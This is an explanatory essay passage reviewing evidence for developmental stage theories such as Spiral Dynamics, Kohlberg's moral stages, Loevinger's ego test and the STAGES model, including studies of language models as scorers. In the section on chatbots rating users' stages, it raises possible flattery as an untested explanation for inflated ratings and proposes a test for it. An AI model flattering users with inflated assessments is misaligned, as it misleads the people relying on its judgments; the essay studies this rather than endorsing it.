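Commons's hierarchical complexity can also be used to score what people say. The best-known such system comes from Lectica, the testing organisation of the developmental psychologist Theo Dawson. The scorer judges how abstract an argument's ideas are and how many layers of coordination connect them. The score doesn't depend on the topic or on whether the argument is for or against stealing the drug. Dawson has reported that trained analysts agree to within half a level in roughly 80 to 97% of cases.

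Lectica, like Commons, scores the performance rather than the person. Reams explains that ego development tests instead look for a person's centre of gravity. A Lectica score for an essay on management therefore applies only to that essay, and the same writer might score much lower on climate policy.

John Oliver, who is certified in Lectica's method, considers its evidence of reliability the most convincing in the field. But in a forum thread, *Empirical research and evidence for spiral dynamics stages*, he adds that the trade-off is leaving out people's values, and that someone can score very high while defending a very immoral view of the world. A Lectica score therefore can't be used to determine whether a person is Orange or Green.

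### Tests of Graves's levels

Graves's judges sorted essays by hand, which took months. Consultants wanted something quicker, and several produced questionnaires. VanDongen's 1981 dissertation on accounting education describes the ones by Vince Flowers and Charles Hughes, whose firm in Dallas used them to advise managers on how to talk to employees. Each questionnaire has eight questions, with six possible answers per question, one for each level from the second to the seventh. One question asks what kind of boss the person likes. The table paraphrases the answers and adds the colours later assigned to the levels.

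| Level | The boss I like |
|---|---|
| 2 (Purple) | Tells me exactly what to do, and does it with me |
| 3 (Red) | Is tough and lets me be tough too |
| 4 (Blue) | Makes the decisions, sticks to them and has everyone follow the rules |
| 5 (Orange) | Asks no questions as long as I get the job done |
| 6 (Green) | Is more of a friend than a boss, and gets us working in harmony |
| 7 (Yellow) | Gives me the information I need and lets me do the job my way |

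For each of the eight questions, the person divides twelve points among six answers, and the scorer adds up the points for each level. In VanDongen's example, someone gives 55 of the 96 points to level six and 25 to level four, which counts as functioning at both levels. Because the total is fixed, giving more points to one answer leaves fewer for the others, so a person can't score high on every level. Nobody can score at Turquoise because no answer represents it.

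Separate questionnaires covered work, home, religion and learning, because a person might want a strong leader at work but rule the household without regard for anyone else. This fits Graves's advice to ask at what level a person thinks about a particular issue.

Graves thought that people who built tests for his levels were mostly measuring the wrong thing. In *Dr. Graves on Assessment*, a passage from his book manuscript, Graves (1977) acknowledges that some of them had found their tests less successful than his writings had led them to hope. He wrote that either the theory was inadequate or they had misunderstood what to assess. He argued that tests should focus "not on what the person thinks but how s/he thinks", and on how people hold their beliefs rather than which beliefs they hold.

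Almost anyone answering the question about bosses might like one who shares information and then leaves them alone. A Red employee might want this to avoid being pushed around, and an Orange one to get a bonus sooner. Only their reasons would tell them apart, and the questionnaire doesn't record reasons. Kohlberg asked for reasons in his interviews, which is how he could score a boy who talked about funerals and a boy who talked about cooking at the same stage.

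Graves tried a method that did not rely on people's opinions. *Personality Structure and Perceptual Readiness* (Graves, Huntley and LaBier, 1965) tested whether people at different levels are ready to perceive different things. Graves used a tachistoscope, which flashes a word for a fraction of a second, and predicted that people would recognise words associated with their own level fastest. "Obey" and "order" stood for DQ, "risk" and "practical" for ER, "team" and "together" for FS, and "being" and "free" for the seventh level. However, experience could produce the same result, since a soldier sees the word "obey" more often than most people do, whatever his level. Checking the prediction also requires already knowing people's levels, so the method is better suited to testing the theory than to assessing a stranger.

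Much of the academic work on questionnaires for Graves's levels was done at Beck's university, North Texas. Students there wrote about fifteen theses and dissertations on value systems between 1975 and 1980. Marilyn Hurlbut tried to design a test of the levels in her 1979 dissertation. In 1983, Wee Leung Lee, at the University of North Carolina, wrote a dissertation on the reliability and validity of a scale for some of the levels.

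*A Descriptive Comparison of the Values for Living Test* (Books, 1977) examined a questionnaire that Beck and Cowan had written that year. In the study, 188 people took the questionnaire and the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical test for depression, paranoia and similar problems. Three of the questionnaire's six value scales (egocentric, sociocentric and individualistic) correlated significantly with several of the MMPI's thirteen scales. About four of the 78 possible correlations between the two tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Any real correlations would show only that the questionnaire measures something about personality, which could as easily be sociability or impulsiveness as a level of existence.

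Books also reports an earlier dissertation by Harvey Rishe, who compared a similar questionnaire with an inventory of self-actualisation. Scores for the low levels correlated negatively with the inventory, and scores for the high levels correlated positively. This result looks more favourable to the levels, but the inventory was built around Maslow's ideal of a healthy person, which Graves's seventh level resembles. People who like that ideal would probably choose similar answers on both.

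Commercial users have presumably collected far more data than the students did. But a critic quoted in the forum thread had heard only some statistics from practitioners, and knew of no published data set large enough and described well enough for an outsider to check. Someone whose consultant places them at Yellow will therefore have trouble finding out how inaccurate the result might be.

### How wide the margin of error is

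An invented example gives an idea of the size. Suppose that scores on some test have a standard deviation of one stage and that the test's reliability is 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. The standard error of one person's score is then

$$\text{SE} = \text{SD}\sqrt{1-r} = 1 \times \sqrt{1-0.8} \approx 0.45 \text{ stage}$$

A 95% band extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 0.88 of a stage, so someone who scores 4.0 could plausibly belong anywhere from 3.1 to 4.9. That band is nearly two stages wide, and most adults fall within two or three stages of each other.

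Comparisons between two people are less certain, because both scores contain error. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.45, or about 0.63, so two scores must differ by about 1.24 stages to pass the 95% threshold. If one job candidate scores 4.5 and another 3.5, this test does not establish that the first is at a later stage.

The same calculation applies to P-scores, which had a standard deviation of 21.74 among Han's undergraduates. If the short test also had a reliability of 0.8, a student who scored 45 would have a 95% band from about 26 to 64. Scores in that band range from those of people who rarely choose post-conventional reasons to those of people who usually do.

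Group averages are more precise than individual scores because random errors partly cancel out. In the invented example, the average for 25 people has a standard error of only about 0.09 of a stage. A test that is too imprecise to compare two colleagues may be good enough to compare two large departments, as long as its errors aren't all in the same direction.

### Language models as scorers

Trained scorers are expensive, and language models can read thousands of answers in an afternoon. Studies of how well the models score answers mostly report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If two raters agree on 60% of cases and would agree on 40% by chance, kappa is (0.60 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.33. Perfect agreement gives 1. A weighted kappa also gives partial credit for near misses, so it tends to be higher when most disagreements are small.

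Bronlet (2025), in *Leveraging on large language model to classify sentences*, used GPT-4o to score sentence completions on STAGES, Terri O'Fallon's reworking of the Loevinger and Cook-Greuter scale. GPT-4o classified each sentence by whether it is about concrete things, abstract ideas or awareness itself, whether it is about an individual or a group, and whether its stance is passive or active. The combination gives one of twelve levels. On 58 sentences that experts had already rated, the weighted kappa between GPT-4o's ratings and the experts' was 0.78.

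That is a good result, but the test was fairly easy. The sentences came from published studies, including one that developed a scoring manual for the stem "A good boss...", and examples in a manual tend to be clearer than what people ordinarily write. Some of the sentences may also have been in GPT-4o's training data. Bronlet expects errors on single sentences to balance out in averages, yet the kappa for averages of ten sentences was lower, at 0.71. Averages vary less than single sentences, which can lower kappa by itself. He recommends the method for groups and says explicitly that he doesn't want it to lead to automated assessment of individuals.

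This method relies heavily on vocabulary. Bronlet's instructions to the model list words that mark a sentence as collective, including "team", "family", "humanity", "bus" and "train". Language that expresses uncertainty counts as a sign of abstract thought. The model is supposed to judge a sentence's main focus, but someone who knew the instructions could probably score a level or two higher by writing about humanity and using words like "perhaps".

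Xiao and colleagues compared language-model and human ratings of sentences completed by 83 real people. Three human raters with a basic grounding in Kegan's theory scored each person's twenty sentences. All three agreed on the stage of 23 people, two of the three agreed on 52, and each chose a different stage for the other eight. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the same answers. The language-model rating matched the human consensus exactly for 46% of people and came within half a stage for 83%, with a weighted kappa of 0.49.

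On the weighted measure, which gives credit for near misses, the models agreed with the consensus about as well as the two human raters who agreed least with each other. Pairs of human raters ranged from 0.49 to 0.81 on that measure. Without credit for near misses, the three human raters had a kappa of only 0.31 among themselves, which makes the models look better than the humans. The models also gave slightly lower ratings, averaging 3.44 against the humans' 3.62.

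The models had done far better on invented people. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 138 sets of answers as people at known stages, and three models, including Gemini, identified every stage correctly. Human raters got 65% of a sample exactly right. The models did better mostly because each invented person's answers were almost all at one stage, while real people's answers were scattered across stages. Smaller models made more mistakes, and most tended to rate people too high.

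The length of the answers can also affect the assigned stage. When Gemini placed GPT-3.5 Turbo at Stage 2, it cited single-word answers, such as "Disappointed" and "Negotiate", as a reason, although the test's instructions allow them. A busy or laconic person who followed those instructions could be rated the same way. Human raters were told to lower their confidence when answers were very short, but the prompt for the language models didn't include this instruction.

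Language models do better on some narrower tests. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025) reports correlations above 0.85 between human raters and two models fine-tuned to judge how hostile people think others are, compared with 0.88 and 0.93 between the human raters themselves. In *Automatic Scoring of an Open-Response Measure of Advanced Mind-Reading*, models scored answers about what other people are thinking with over 90% accuracy on average, and on most questions they agreed with the lead coder more than two trained humans did. In both tests, the scorer judges something much more specific than how a person makes sense of their life. Agreement also may not carry over to a new setting. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement on student work was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution.

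Some psychologists also use AI to interpret the results. A sample application in ABPP's *From Data to Depth* uses ChatGPT-4o to summarize a person's strengths and weaknesses from their earliest memories and ego development levels. A good kappa for assigning the levels would not be evidence that such a summary is right.

Many people will ask their chatbot what stage they are at instead of taking a test. Xiao and colleagues had participants do roughly this, with the chatbot judging from their past conversations. For the 69 people with complete data, the chatbots' average rating was 4.15, compared with 3.67 from human raters who read the participants' questionnaires. Agreement between the two sets of ratings was barely above chance (kappa = 0.02), and for 41% of people the ratings differed by at least a full stage. The chatbots gave no stage in 11 of 77 cases, nine of which involved ChatGPT.

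Flattery is an obvious possible explanation, since a chatbot that tends to please its users may rate them highly. Xiao and colleagues did not test for this and attribute the result to the medium instead. People ask chatbots about plans, problems and decisions, which may make them sound more self-directed than they do when finishing a sentence about a broken promise. Some of the chatbots were also different models from the one that scored the questionnaires, which could have affected the ratings. To measure the effect of flattery, researchers could give the same model the same conversations twice, presented once as its own user's and once as a stranger's.

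## Whether the evidence supports stages in a fixed order

A reliable test can measure something that has no stages. Height can be measured reliably, and children pass 120, 130 and 140 centimetres in a fixed order without skipping any, but these heights are not stages. To show that people go through stages, researchers need evidence that everyone changes in the same order and that the steps differ in kind.

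The best evidence about order comes from testing the same people repeatedly over many years. Comparing people of different ages at one time is cheaper but can mislead, because older people may have had less schooling or grown up with different ideas. If people go through the stages in a fixed order, few should move backwards and nobody should skip a stage. Scorers with no stake in the theory and researchers in countries with different schools, laws and religions should find the same pattern.

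Some people will appear to go backwards even if nobody does. Take a test with a reliability of 0.8, on which the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.63 of a stage, and suppose that everyone really advances by 0.3 of a stage between two rounds of testing. The share of people whose scores fall would be

$$P(\text{fall}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.3}{0.63}\right) \approx 0.32$$

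where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Almost a third of people would seem to regress through measurement error alone. Researchers therefore need to know how often scores fall when people retake the test after a few weeks, too soon for much real change.

### What remains of the evidence for Spiral Dynamics

Nobody can check Graves's sequence against his data. Late in life he threw out all but a few of the essays, along with any notes the judges had made. According to an account quoted in *Paradigm Shifts and Progress in Cultural Evolution*, a forum thread, several people had seen the material, so there is little doubt that it existed, and some of it may still be in a box at Union College. But no outsider ever re-sorted the essays to see whether the same categories would emerge. The contributor who quotes this account thinks Beck and Cowan's data disappeared too, after their National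 Values Center closed.

The loss of the students' essays matters most for Graves's claim that students who changed their view centrally always took the same next step. He measured each student repeatedly, by having them write an essay and then defend or revise it twice, but without the essays nobody can count how many students made each move. If 30 students gave up calculating self-expression and all of them turned to self-denial for acceptance, the true rate of exceptions could still be almost 10%. With only ten students, it could be 26%.

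Students also made the revisions within about twelve weeks, in a course that Graves graded. He told them that he would mark their papers partly on their agreement with established psychological fact, and before the last revision he had them study what established psychologists had written about maturity. A student who moved towards the ideal of a self-expressing person who harms nobody may have reached a new level of existence, but may also have been influenced by what psychologists admired in the 1950s.

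All the essays came from people who had chosen to study psychology with Graves. In the 1970s he gathered more data from prisoners, industrial workers and other colleges, but he left no clear record of how he collected it or how much it changed the theory. Even a perfect study of his students would not have supported Beige or Purple, which he took from anthropological reading, and the evidence for Turquoise would have come from a handful of people.

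Allan Combs, who shares credit with Wilber for a well-known integral model, raised several of these problems in a 2007 review of *The Never Ending Quest*. He worried about the narrow sample and pointed out that the two lowest levels came from a different source than the rest. He found no direct evidence for Graves's claims about the brain. He thought the historical dates fitted modern scholarship on the history of consciousness, but that Graves's data could not support them. Combs was not hostile to the theory and saw broad similarities between it and the better-researched theories of Kohlberg and Kegan.

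Reitter is also sympathetic, but his verdict varies by level. He finds Red, Blue and Orange convincing as descriptions of ancient empires, medieval religion and the Enlightenment, and thinks Graves was original in treating them as a sequence that people still go through today. Beige and Purple seem to him too remote to say much about. He considers Yellow and Turquoise inspirational but "without adequate foundation" as stages that anyone can currently observe. He says Graves hoped to win broad acceptance with many examples and "vague evidence".

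Reitter also tests the theory against the history of art. The theory treats innovation as typical of Orange, so artists should have innovated most in the modern period and less as Green emerged. But Western music and painting changed gradually for centuries, and then in the early twentieth century, when Reitter thinks Green was arriving, artists abandoned tonality and representation almost at once. He responds by redefining each level as a tension between a new value and the previous level's value, so that Orange's innovation is restrained until Green. This may describe art history better, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any mixture of old and new values will now fit some level.

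### A brain-imaging study

Because Graves inferred his brain systems from behaviour, a study that looked at brains directly could in principle support his theory. *Moral Concepts Set Decision Strategies to Abstract Values* (Caspers, Heim and colleagues, 2011) is the study usually cited. The researchers scanned 38 healthy German speakers while they pressed a button to choose the more appealing word in each of 540 pairs. Half of the 36 words were individualistic, such as "power" and "autonomy", and half were collectivistic, such as "tradition" and "community". Each half had three levels of complexity, rising from values about oneself and one's family to those of a peer group and then to those about all of humanity.

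A cluster analysis of the choices divided the participants into 14 individualists and 24 collectivists. While choosing, the collectivists showed more activity in parts of the parietal, cingulate and frontal cortex, and the individualists showed more in the left amygdala. Caspers and colleagues interpret the collectivists' pattern as weighing the options and the individualists' as a "fight-and-flight" strategy. People also took longer to choose a word that went against their overall profile, as Graves would have predicted.

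Caspers and colleagues did not find the three levels in their data, reporting that further divisions by level "could not be reliably established". Their study is therefore not evidence that the brains of people at Blue and Green differ, since both groups would count as collectivists. They also scanned each person only once, so the study can't show the order in which people develop.

Even the split between the two groups is weak evidence for Graves's brain systems, because any lasting difference in what people like presumably corresponds to some difference in their brains, whether or not a stage causes it. The amygdala result is also the weaker of the two, because it passed only a threshold that doesn't correct for the number of places in the brain that the researchers examined. Ten of the 14 individualists were men, compared with 11 of the 24 collectivists, so sex may explain part of the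 difference. The slower responses are unsurprising, because a person's profile is a summary of the same choices, and people tend to hesitate over choices that are close for them.

### Twenty years of Kohlberg's interviews

Defenders of Spiral Dynamics often argue that the evidence for better-studied theories also supports it, because its levels resemble theirs. Kohlberg's theory has the most direct evidence about order. *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1983) followed 58 boys from the Chicago area for twenty years, starting when they were 10, 13 or 16, with interviews every three or four years. Nobody skipped a stage, and scores fell from one interview to the next in only about 4% of cases. Scores fell more than twice as often when people retook the interview after a short interval, so measurement error is enough to explain the reversals.

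Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook graph of these data, shows the general pattern. Stages 1 and 2 decline steeply in early adolescence, Stage 3 rises and then falls, and Stage 4 keeps rising into young adulthood. Stage 5 also becomes more common with age but remains rare.

The absence of skipped stages is weaker evidence than it seems, because the boys typically advanced by less than a stage between interviews. Anything that grows this slowly will pass through every intermediate value, as height does. The consistency of the answers is better evidence for stages. About two-thirds of each person's reasoning fell at a single stage, and nearly all the rest at one next to it. If people picked up moral arguments one at a time, without any underlying structure, their answers would probably be spread across more stages.

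An earlier analysis of the same boys, published by Kohlberg and Richard Kramer in 1969, reported that about a fifth of those who went to college seemed to drop back to Stage 2, because they had started saying that morality was relative and people should do what they liked. Kohlberg eventually decided that the scoring was wrong, because these students, unlike a ten-year-old at Stage 2, understood the conventional morality they were rejecting. He and Colby rebuilt the scoring system, using interviews with seven of the boys to write the new manual, and most of the reversals disappeared.

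It is reasonable to revise a measure that gives a sceptical student the same score as a self-interested child. But redefining the stages after seeing who went backwards makes a fixed order easier to find, so the revised system needed a test on new people. Studies in Turkey and on an Israeli kibbutz provided one, following people over several years and again finding few reversals. Kohlberg co-authored both studies, however, so they are not fully independent.

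Snarey, who led the kibbutz study, later reviewed the whole theory with Samuelson. In *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas* (2014), they conclude that the stages differ in kind, form structured wholes and follow an invariant sequence. They add that brain scans distinguish lower-stage from higher-stage reasoning. Like the study of word pairs, the scans are limited because they compare people or answers at one time. The main evidence comes from the interviews, which support the order of the first four stages fairly well. The interviews include few cases of Stage 5 and provide no support for Stage 6, which Kohlberg had stopped scoring.

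### Evidence from other cultures

In 1985 Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. In the studies that followed people over time, people rarely skipped stages or regressed. Stages 1 to 4 appeared in virtually all the cultures. The main exception was Stage 5. Researchers found some Stage 5 reasoning in most cities, Western or not, but none in the tribal and village societies. Snarey and Samuelson now say that some principled reasoning appears in every complex society with a developed school system, such as India, Japan and Taiwan.

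*Moral Judgment Development across Cultures* (2007), by John Gibbs, Snarey and others, covered another 75 studies in 23 countries. Gibbs had replaced the long interview with a questionnaire about everyday values such as keeping promises and telling the truth. The early stages again appeared in roughly the expected order by age. Most of these studies compared different people of different ages, so they can't show that each person went through the stages in that order. The questionnaire also stops at Stage 4, so it provides no evidence for or against post-conventional reasoning.

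Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, also judged that the criteria for a strict stage model hold across cultures. *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, summarises the research as finding that people everywhere move through the stages in the same order but at different speeds.

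The absence of Stage 5 from villages may mean that village life rarely confronts people with the conflicts between law and principle that lead to it. Or villagers may reason from principles that aren't in Kohlberg's manual. Snarey had found such reasoning on the kibbutz, where some members argued from collective equality in ways the manual didn't cover. He and Samuelson report that research outside the white Western population has found a range of genuine ethical principles that Kohlberg's theory doesn't address. The Maricopa chapter adds that putting individual principles above tradition and law conflicts with collectivist values.

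If the second explanation is even partly right, we can't treat a low score in a village as evidence of less development. This objection is weaker against the order of the first four stages, because that order doesn't depend on which principles define the highest stages.

### Loevinger's test

Loevinger's sentence completion test has been studied more than most personality measures of its kind. Scores for ego level rise through adolescence and level off in early adulthood. *Intelligence and maturity*, a 2004 meta-analysis by Lawrence Cohn and Michiel Westenberg, examined whether the test really measures intelligence. It found average correlations between ego level and intelligence of 0.20 to 0.34, so the two share only about 4 to 12% of their variance. In 16 studies that controlled for intelligence, 94% of the statistical tests still found a relation between ego level and another variable,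 such as aggressive behaviour.

The scores measure something besides intelligence, but a trait without stages, such as conscientiousness, could produce the same results. Researchers have to follow people over time to find evidence of a sequence, and the results here are weaker than Kohlberg's. When Loevinger and her colleagues retested college students in the 1980s, some groups gained a little, but the women at one university scored lower than when they arrived. Kitchener, King and colleagues, in *A longitudinal study of moral and ego development in young adults*, tested 61 people in 1977 and again in 1979. They also measured verbal ability, since people with a good vocabulary may simply write more impressive sentences. Two rounds of testing can show whether scores rise, but not whether people go through four or five stages one at a time.

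The single stage assigned to a person also depends on the cut-offs applied to their 36 answers. Slightly different cut-offs would place some people at different stages based on the same answers. Murray's *Investigating the Validity of the Ogive Aggregation Method* used 740 scored surveys to examine suspected problems with these cut-offs and the properties of individual sentence stems, which earlier research had not addressed.

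Better scoring won't settle whether the stages are real. *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions* describes a language-model system that reproduced expert ratings on new data, and again in a blinded comparison with a separately trained scorer. But the system's developers say they have "more preliminary" evidence that their indicators, such as language complexity, are dimensions of developmental structure.

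### The dispute over STAGES

People who work with Loevinger's test have argued publicly about what counts as validation. O'Fallon's STAGES model replaces the long descriptions of each ego level with three distinctions and adds new levels at the top. O'Fallon had been trained to score Cook-Greuter's version of the test. *Integral Theory Making and the Need for Empirical Rigor*, a public letter by Cook-Greuter, Wilber and Sharma (2017), makes eleven objections to the new model.

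The most serious objections to O'Fallon's model concern the evidence for its top levels. In a letter, Cook-Greuter and her co-authors say that O'Fallon sought out people she thought could give very late-stage answers, often people who had taken the test before or whom she regarded as spiritual exemplars. The dozen or so answers that Cook-Greuter saw were extremely complex, and many echoed spiritual literature. A theorist who looks for advanced people and then describes what they write will get a description of people she admires, whether or not anybody develops into them. Cook-Greuter and her co-authors also object that O'Fallon advertised the model as statistically validated based on one unreplicated study of about 150 people, and they suggest that such claims need 500 to 1,000 people.

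O'Fallon, Murray and colleagues (2017), in *A Response to Critiques of the STAGES Developmental Model*, admitted that they had announced the validation too early, before anyone could read a report of it, and said they had since removed the claim from their website. They disputed the other criticisms. The two systems divide the levels in the same way up to Strategist, which STAGES numbers 4.5. For these levels, O'Fallon's team had compared the new scores with the old ones on about 75 completed tests, and rated the result excellent. For the higher levels, they had measured only how well the new scorers agreed, on about 75 more tests, and rated the result substantial. They also pointed out that Cook-Greuter and Sharma run a business that competes with O'Fallon's, and acknowledged their own commercial interest.

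O'Fallon's side has the better argument about sample size. The number of people a study needs depends on what it is estimating, and 75 can be enough to estimate how well two scoring methods agree. But testing each person only once wouldn't show that anyone moves through the levels in order, even with a thousand people.

The full study was published as O'Fallon, Polissar and colleagues' *The validation of a new scoring method for assessing ego development* (2020). In *An Examination of the STAGES Scoring System*, Merckoll argued that the claim of validation fails because the two methods too often give a person different levels. Murray (2023), in *A Response to "An Examination of the STAGES Scoring System"*, conceded that exact agreement was far below the 85% that scorers in this tradition expect of each other, but he considered the results "great" when measured with weighted kappa, which gives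 credit for near misses.

Both descriptions can be true of the same data. Imagine people spread evenly over eight levels, and two scoring methods that agree exactly on half of them and differ by one level on the other half. The average distance between the two scores is 0.5 of a level, against 2.625 if the scores were unrelated. With penalties proportional to distance,

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{0.5}{2.625} \approx 0.81$$

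which just reaches the range that Murray calls "very strong". Half of the people have nevertheless received the wrong level from one method or the other. If everyone fell within four levels, the same rate of error would give a kappa of only 0.60. O'Fallon's team deliberately took similar numbers from each level for the comparison between methods, so agreement would probably be lower among ordinary adults, most of whom are near the middle.

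The right statistic depends on the use. Weighted kappa is sensible for Murray's stated aim, which is to test whether two scales put people in roughly the same order. A client who has paid to learn their level cares more about exact agreement, and Murray says he would never guarantee that the two systems will match for an individual. He also says that the first scorers had only minimal training and that later ones agree much better. He cites two longitudinal studies, but on the narrower question of whether answers at the highest levels become simpler or more complex.

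### Complexity and the Rasch model

The best evidence for separate steps comes from research on hierarchical complexity. Researchers there often use the Rasch model, which places people and tasks on a single scale. If a person's ability is $\theta$ and a task's difficulty is $b$, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A person whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and a person one unit above has a 73% chance. If the orders of complexity are real, tasks of the same order should have similar difficulties, with gaps between one order and the next. Commons and his colleagues found a correlation of about 0.92 between order of complexity and difficulty in a set of balance-beam problems, in which people work out which side of a loaded beam will go down.

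*The Shape of Development* (2005), by Dawson, Commons and others, extended this approach to moral reasoning. They scored 747 interviews with people aged 5 to 86 and found six levels in the expected sequence. People seemed to progress in spurts separated by plateaus. Both age and schooling predicted a person's level in childhood, but schooling was the better predictor in adults, which suggests that age alone doesn't bring people to the later levels.

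The plateaus are evidence for steps, because a smooth increase in skill would not produce them. The order of the steps is less of a discovery. Nobody can work out 3 × (4 + 1) without being able to add, so addition has to come first, and no experiment could have found otherwise. Commons's order is secure partly because it depends so little on psychology. There is no similar reason why someone has to value success before they can value community.

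*The Listening Society* (2017), by Hanzi Freinacht (the pen name of Daniel Görtz and Emil Ejner Friis), is probably the best-known recent case for stages outside academic psychology, and it relies on Commons. Freinacht thinks the colours of Spiral Dynamics combine four things that can vary separately: how complex a person's thinking is, which cultural ideas they have learned, how they usually feel, and how deeply they have experienced life. Someone might therefore hold very modern ideas but think about them in a simple way. Separating the four is an improvement on using a single colour. But Freinacht then recombines them into overall levels, which he calls effective value memes, and these need separate evidence because Commons's research covers only complexity.

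Freinacht and Graves both extend their levels to whole societies. Brendan Graham Dempsey and Theo Dawson address this in a project on cultural complexity. Scoring old texts could show whether the most complex surviving arguments from one century are more complex than those from an earlier one. It would provide much less evidence about most of the people alive at the time, who couldn't write.

### The case against general stages

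Many developmental psychologists gave up on general stages because the same person performs so unevenly across tasks. Piaget knew of the problem. Children usually understand that flattening a ball of clay doesn't change the amount of clay, yet for another year or two they may think it changes the weight, and they take longer still to accept that the volume stays the same. All three judgments require the same logic, so it is unclear why a child who has reached the stage at which that logic is available can apply it to amount but not to weight.

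People's moral reasoning also varies from one problem to another. Dennis Krebs and his colleagues found that people tended to reason at a lower stage about drink-driving or business deals than about Heinz and the drug. This may be because Heinz's problem is so remote from their lives that they can treat it as a philosophical question.

Robert Siegler's research on arithmetic raises another problem for fixed stages, because children use several methods during the same period. A five-year-old adding 3 and 5 may count from one, count up from five or remember the answer, and may use a different method for the same sum the next day. Siegler describes development as overlapping waves, in which good methods gradually become more common and poor ones less so. The graph of Kohlberg's stages by age has a similar shape. Although it shows groups rather than individual children, it illustrates how smooth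 changes in frequency can look like a sequence of stages.

Tests may also measure familiarity with tests. In Liberia, Michael Cole's research group asked Kpelle farmers to sort food, tools and other objects into groups. The farmers put a knife with an orange, because the knife cuts the orange, and said a wise man would do it this way. When a researcher asked how a fool would do it, they put the food in one group and the tools in another. A tester who hadn't asked that last question would have concluded that the farmers couldn't think in abstract categories.

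Supporters of stages have good replies to much of this. Kurt Fischer argued that each person has a range of levels, performing at a higher level with support than alone, and that sudden jumps appear mainly under the best conditions. Rest and his colleagues stopped describing development as a staircase and measured gradual shifts in how often people prefer each kind of reason. Commons expects the same person to be at different stages on different tasks. The boys in Kohlberg's study were fairly consistent, at least when discussing dilemmas of the same kind.

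All of these replies except the last defend stages by making a weaker claim about them. They treat a stage as a property of someone's performance on one type of task under certain conditions, and a person's overall stage as an average, like an average school mark. That is enough for studying how moral reasoning develops, but it doesn't support saying that a colleague simply is Orange. Nowland, who has experience with STAGES, also sees a tension within the theory, because its later levels involve awareness of context and relationships, yet it describes human development itself as a single line.

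### Why resemblance to a better theory is not enough

Kohlberg's evidence gives good support to one sequence in one area. It would support Spiral Dynamics only if the two theories made the same claims. Both describe a move from self-interest through the rules of a group to something broader, but so do most accounts of growing up, including those without stages. The distinctive claims of Spiral Dynamics are that people alternate between expressing and sacrificing the self, that Green follows Orange, and that an exceptional leap comes after Green. Kohlberg's interviewers didn't test any of these, so his evidence for the part the theories share is no reason to believe them.

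The agreement between theories isn't independent either. Graves borrowed from Maslow's hierarchy, and Wilber placed other theorists' stages side by side. Graves also compared his levels with those of other theorists and concluded that most were compatible with his. Reitter thinks these comparisons led him to overestimate his scientific support. A theorist who lines up two lists of stages can choose which ones to match and explain any left over as gaps in the other list.

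Even a strong correlation between two tests would not be enough. Suppose that scores on a Spiral Dynamics questionnaire correlated at 0.7 with scores on Kohlberg's interview, and that the interview correlated at 0.5 with some outcome, such as keeping promises. The correlation between the questionnaire and the outcome must then lie within

$$0.7 \times 0.5 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.5^2)} = 0.35 \pm 0.62$$

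or anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97. The questionnaire might predict promise-keeping very well, or people who scored higher on it might keep fewer promises. Somebody would have to measure it.

To test whether Green follows Orange, as Spiral Dynamics predicts, researchers could interview a few hundred adults every three or four years and have scorers read the transcripts without knowing their dates. They could then count how many of the people who leave Orange move to Green, return to Blue, or no longer fit any of the listed stages.

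## Whether a later stage makes a person better or more capable

Suppose researchers found in such interviews that nearly everyone who left Orange moved on to Green, as Spiral Dynamics predicts. We would then know that Green comes later, but not whether people at Green are kinder than people at Orange or better at running a company.

People who call one stage "higher" than another may mean that people reach it later, that it involves more complex thinking, that it makes people more competent at some task, or that it makes them morally better. It is easy to slide from one meaning to the next. Take two managers, Maria and Paul, who each have to choose staff for redundancy:

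1. Maria reasons at Kohlberg's Stage 5 and Paul at Stage 4, which comes earlier.
2. Maria's reasoning is therefore more complex than Paul's.
3. She will therefore make better choices about whom to let go.
4. She is therefore a better person than Paul.

Each "therefore" needs its own evidence. Some changes that come late in life, such as trouble remembering names, don't make thinking more complex. More complex thinking isn't always more effective either. Hospitals have cut infections by having doctors follow a five-item checklist when they insert a catheter, which takes less thought than working out each case from scratch. Effective thinking can also serve bad ends. Maria might use her excellent understanding of everybody's interests to get rid of the people most likely to complain about her.

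A single word, such as "wisest", can hide all of these steps. *Are Adult Developmental Stages Real?* (srconstantin, 2017) summarises the theories' view that only a few of the very "wisest" adults reach the top stages. Wisdom normally includes competence and good character, so a reader who takes the word at face value has already accepted line 4.

### Kohlberg's argument that later reasoning is better

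Kohlberg argued that later stages of moral reasoning are better because each separates moral considerations from irrelevant ones more fully than the last. In his dilemma about stealing a drug to save a dying woman, someone whom nobody loves has a weak claim to the drug at Stage 3. At Stage 4, the claim rests on a moral or religious order that outsiders may not accept. At Stage 6, the claim depends on neither affection nor such an order, so the same reasoning applies to everyone.

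Kohlberg also proposed a procedure for finding a fair solution, which he called moral musical chairs. Each person in a dilemma imagines being in everyone else's position and drops any claim that they could not defend from there. A druggist who imagined being Heinz's dying wife would stop insisting that his profit matters more than her life, but she could imagine being the druggist and still insist on her claim. By this procedure, Heinz should steal the drug. Two people at Stage 4 who live under different laws have no comparable way to settle a disagreement.

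Kohlberg had some evidence from psychology too. Rest found that people tend to prefer the most advanced arguments they can understand. People who understand both a Stage 4 and a Stage 5 argument can compare them better than people who understand only one.

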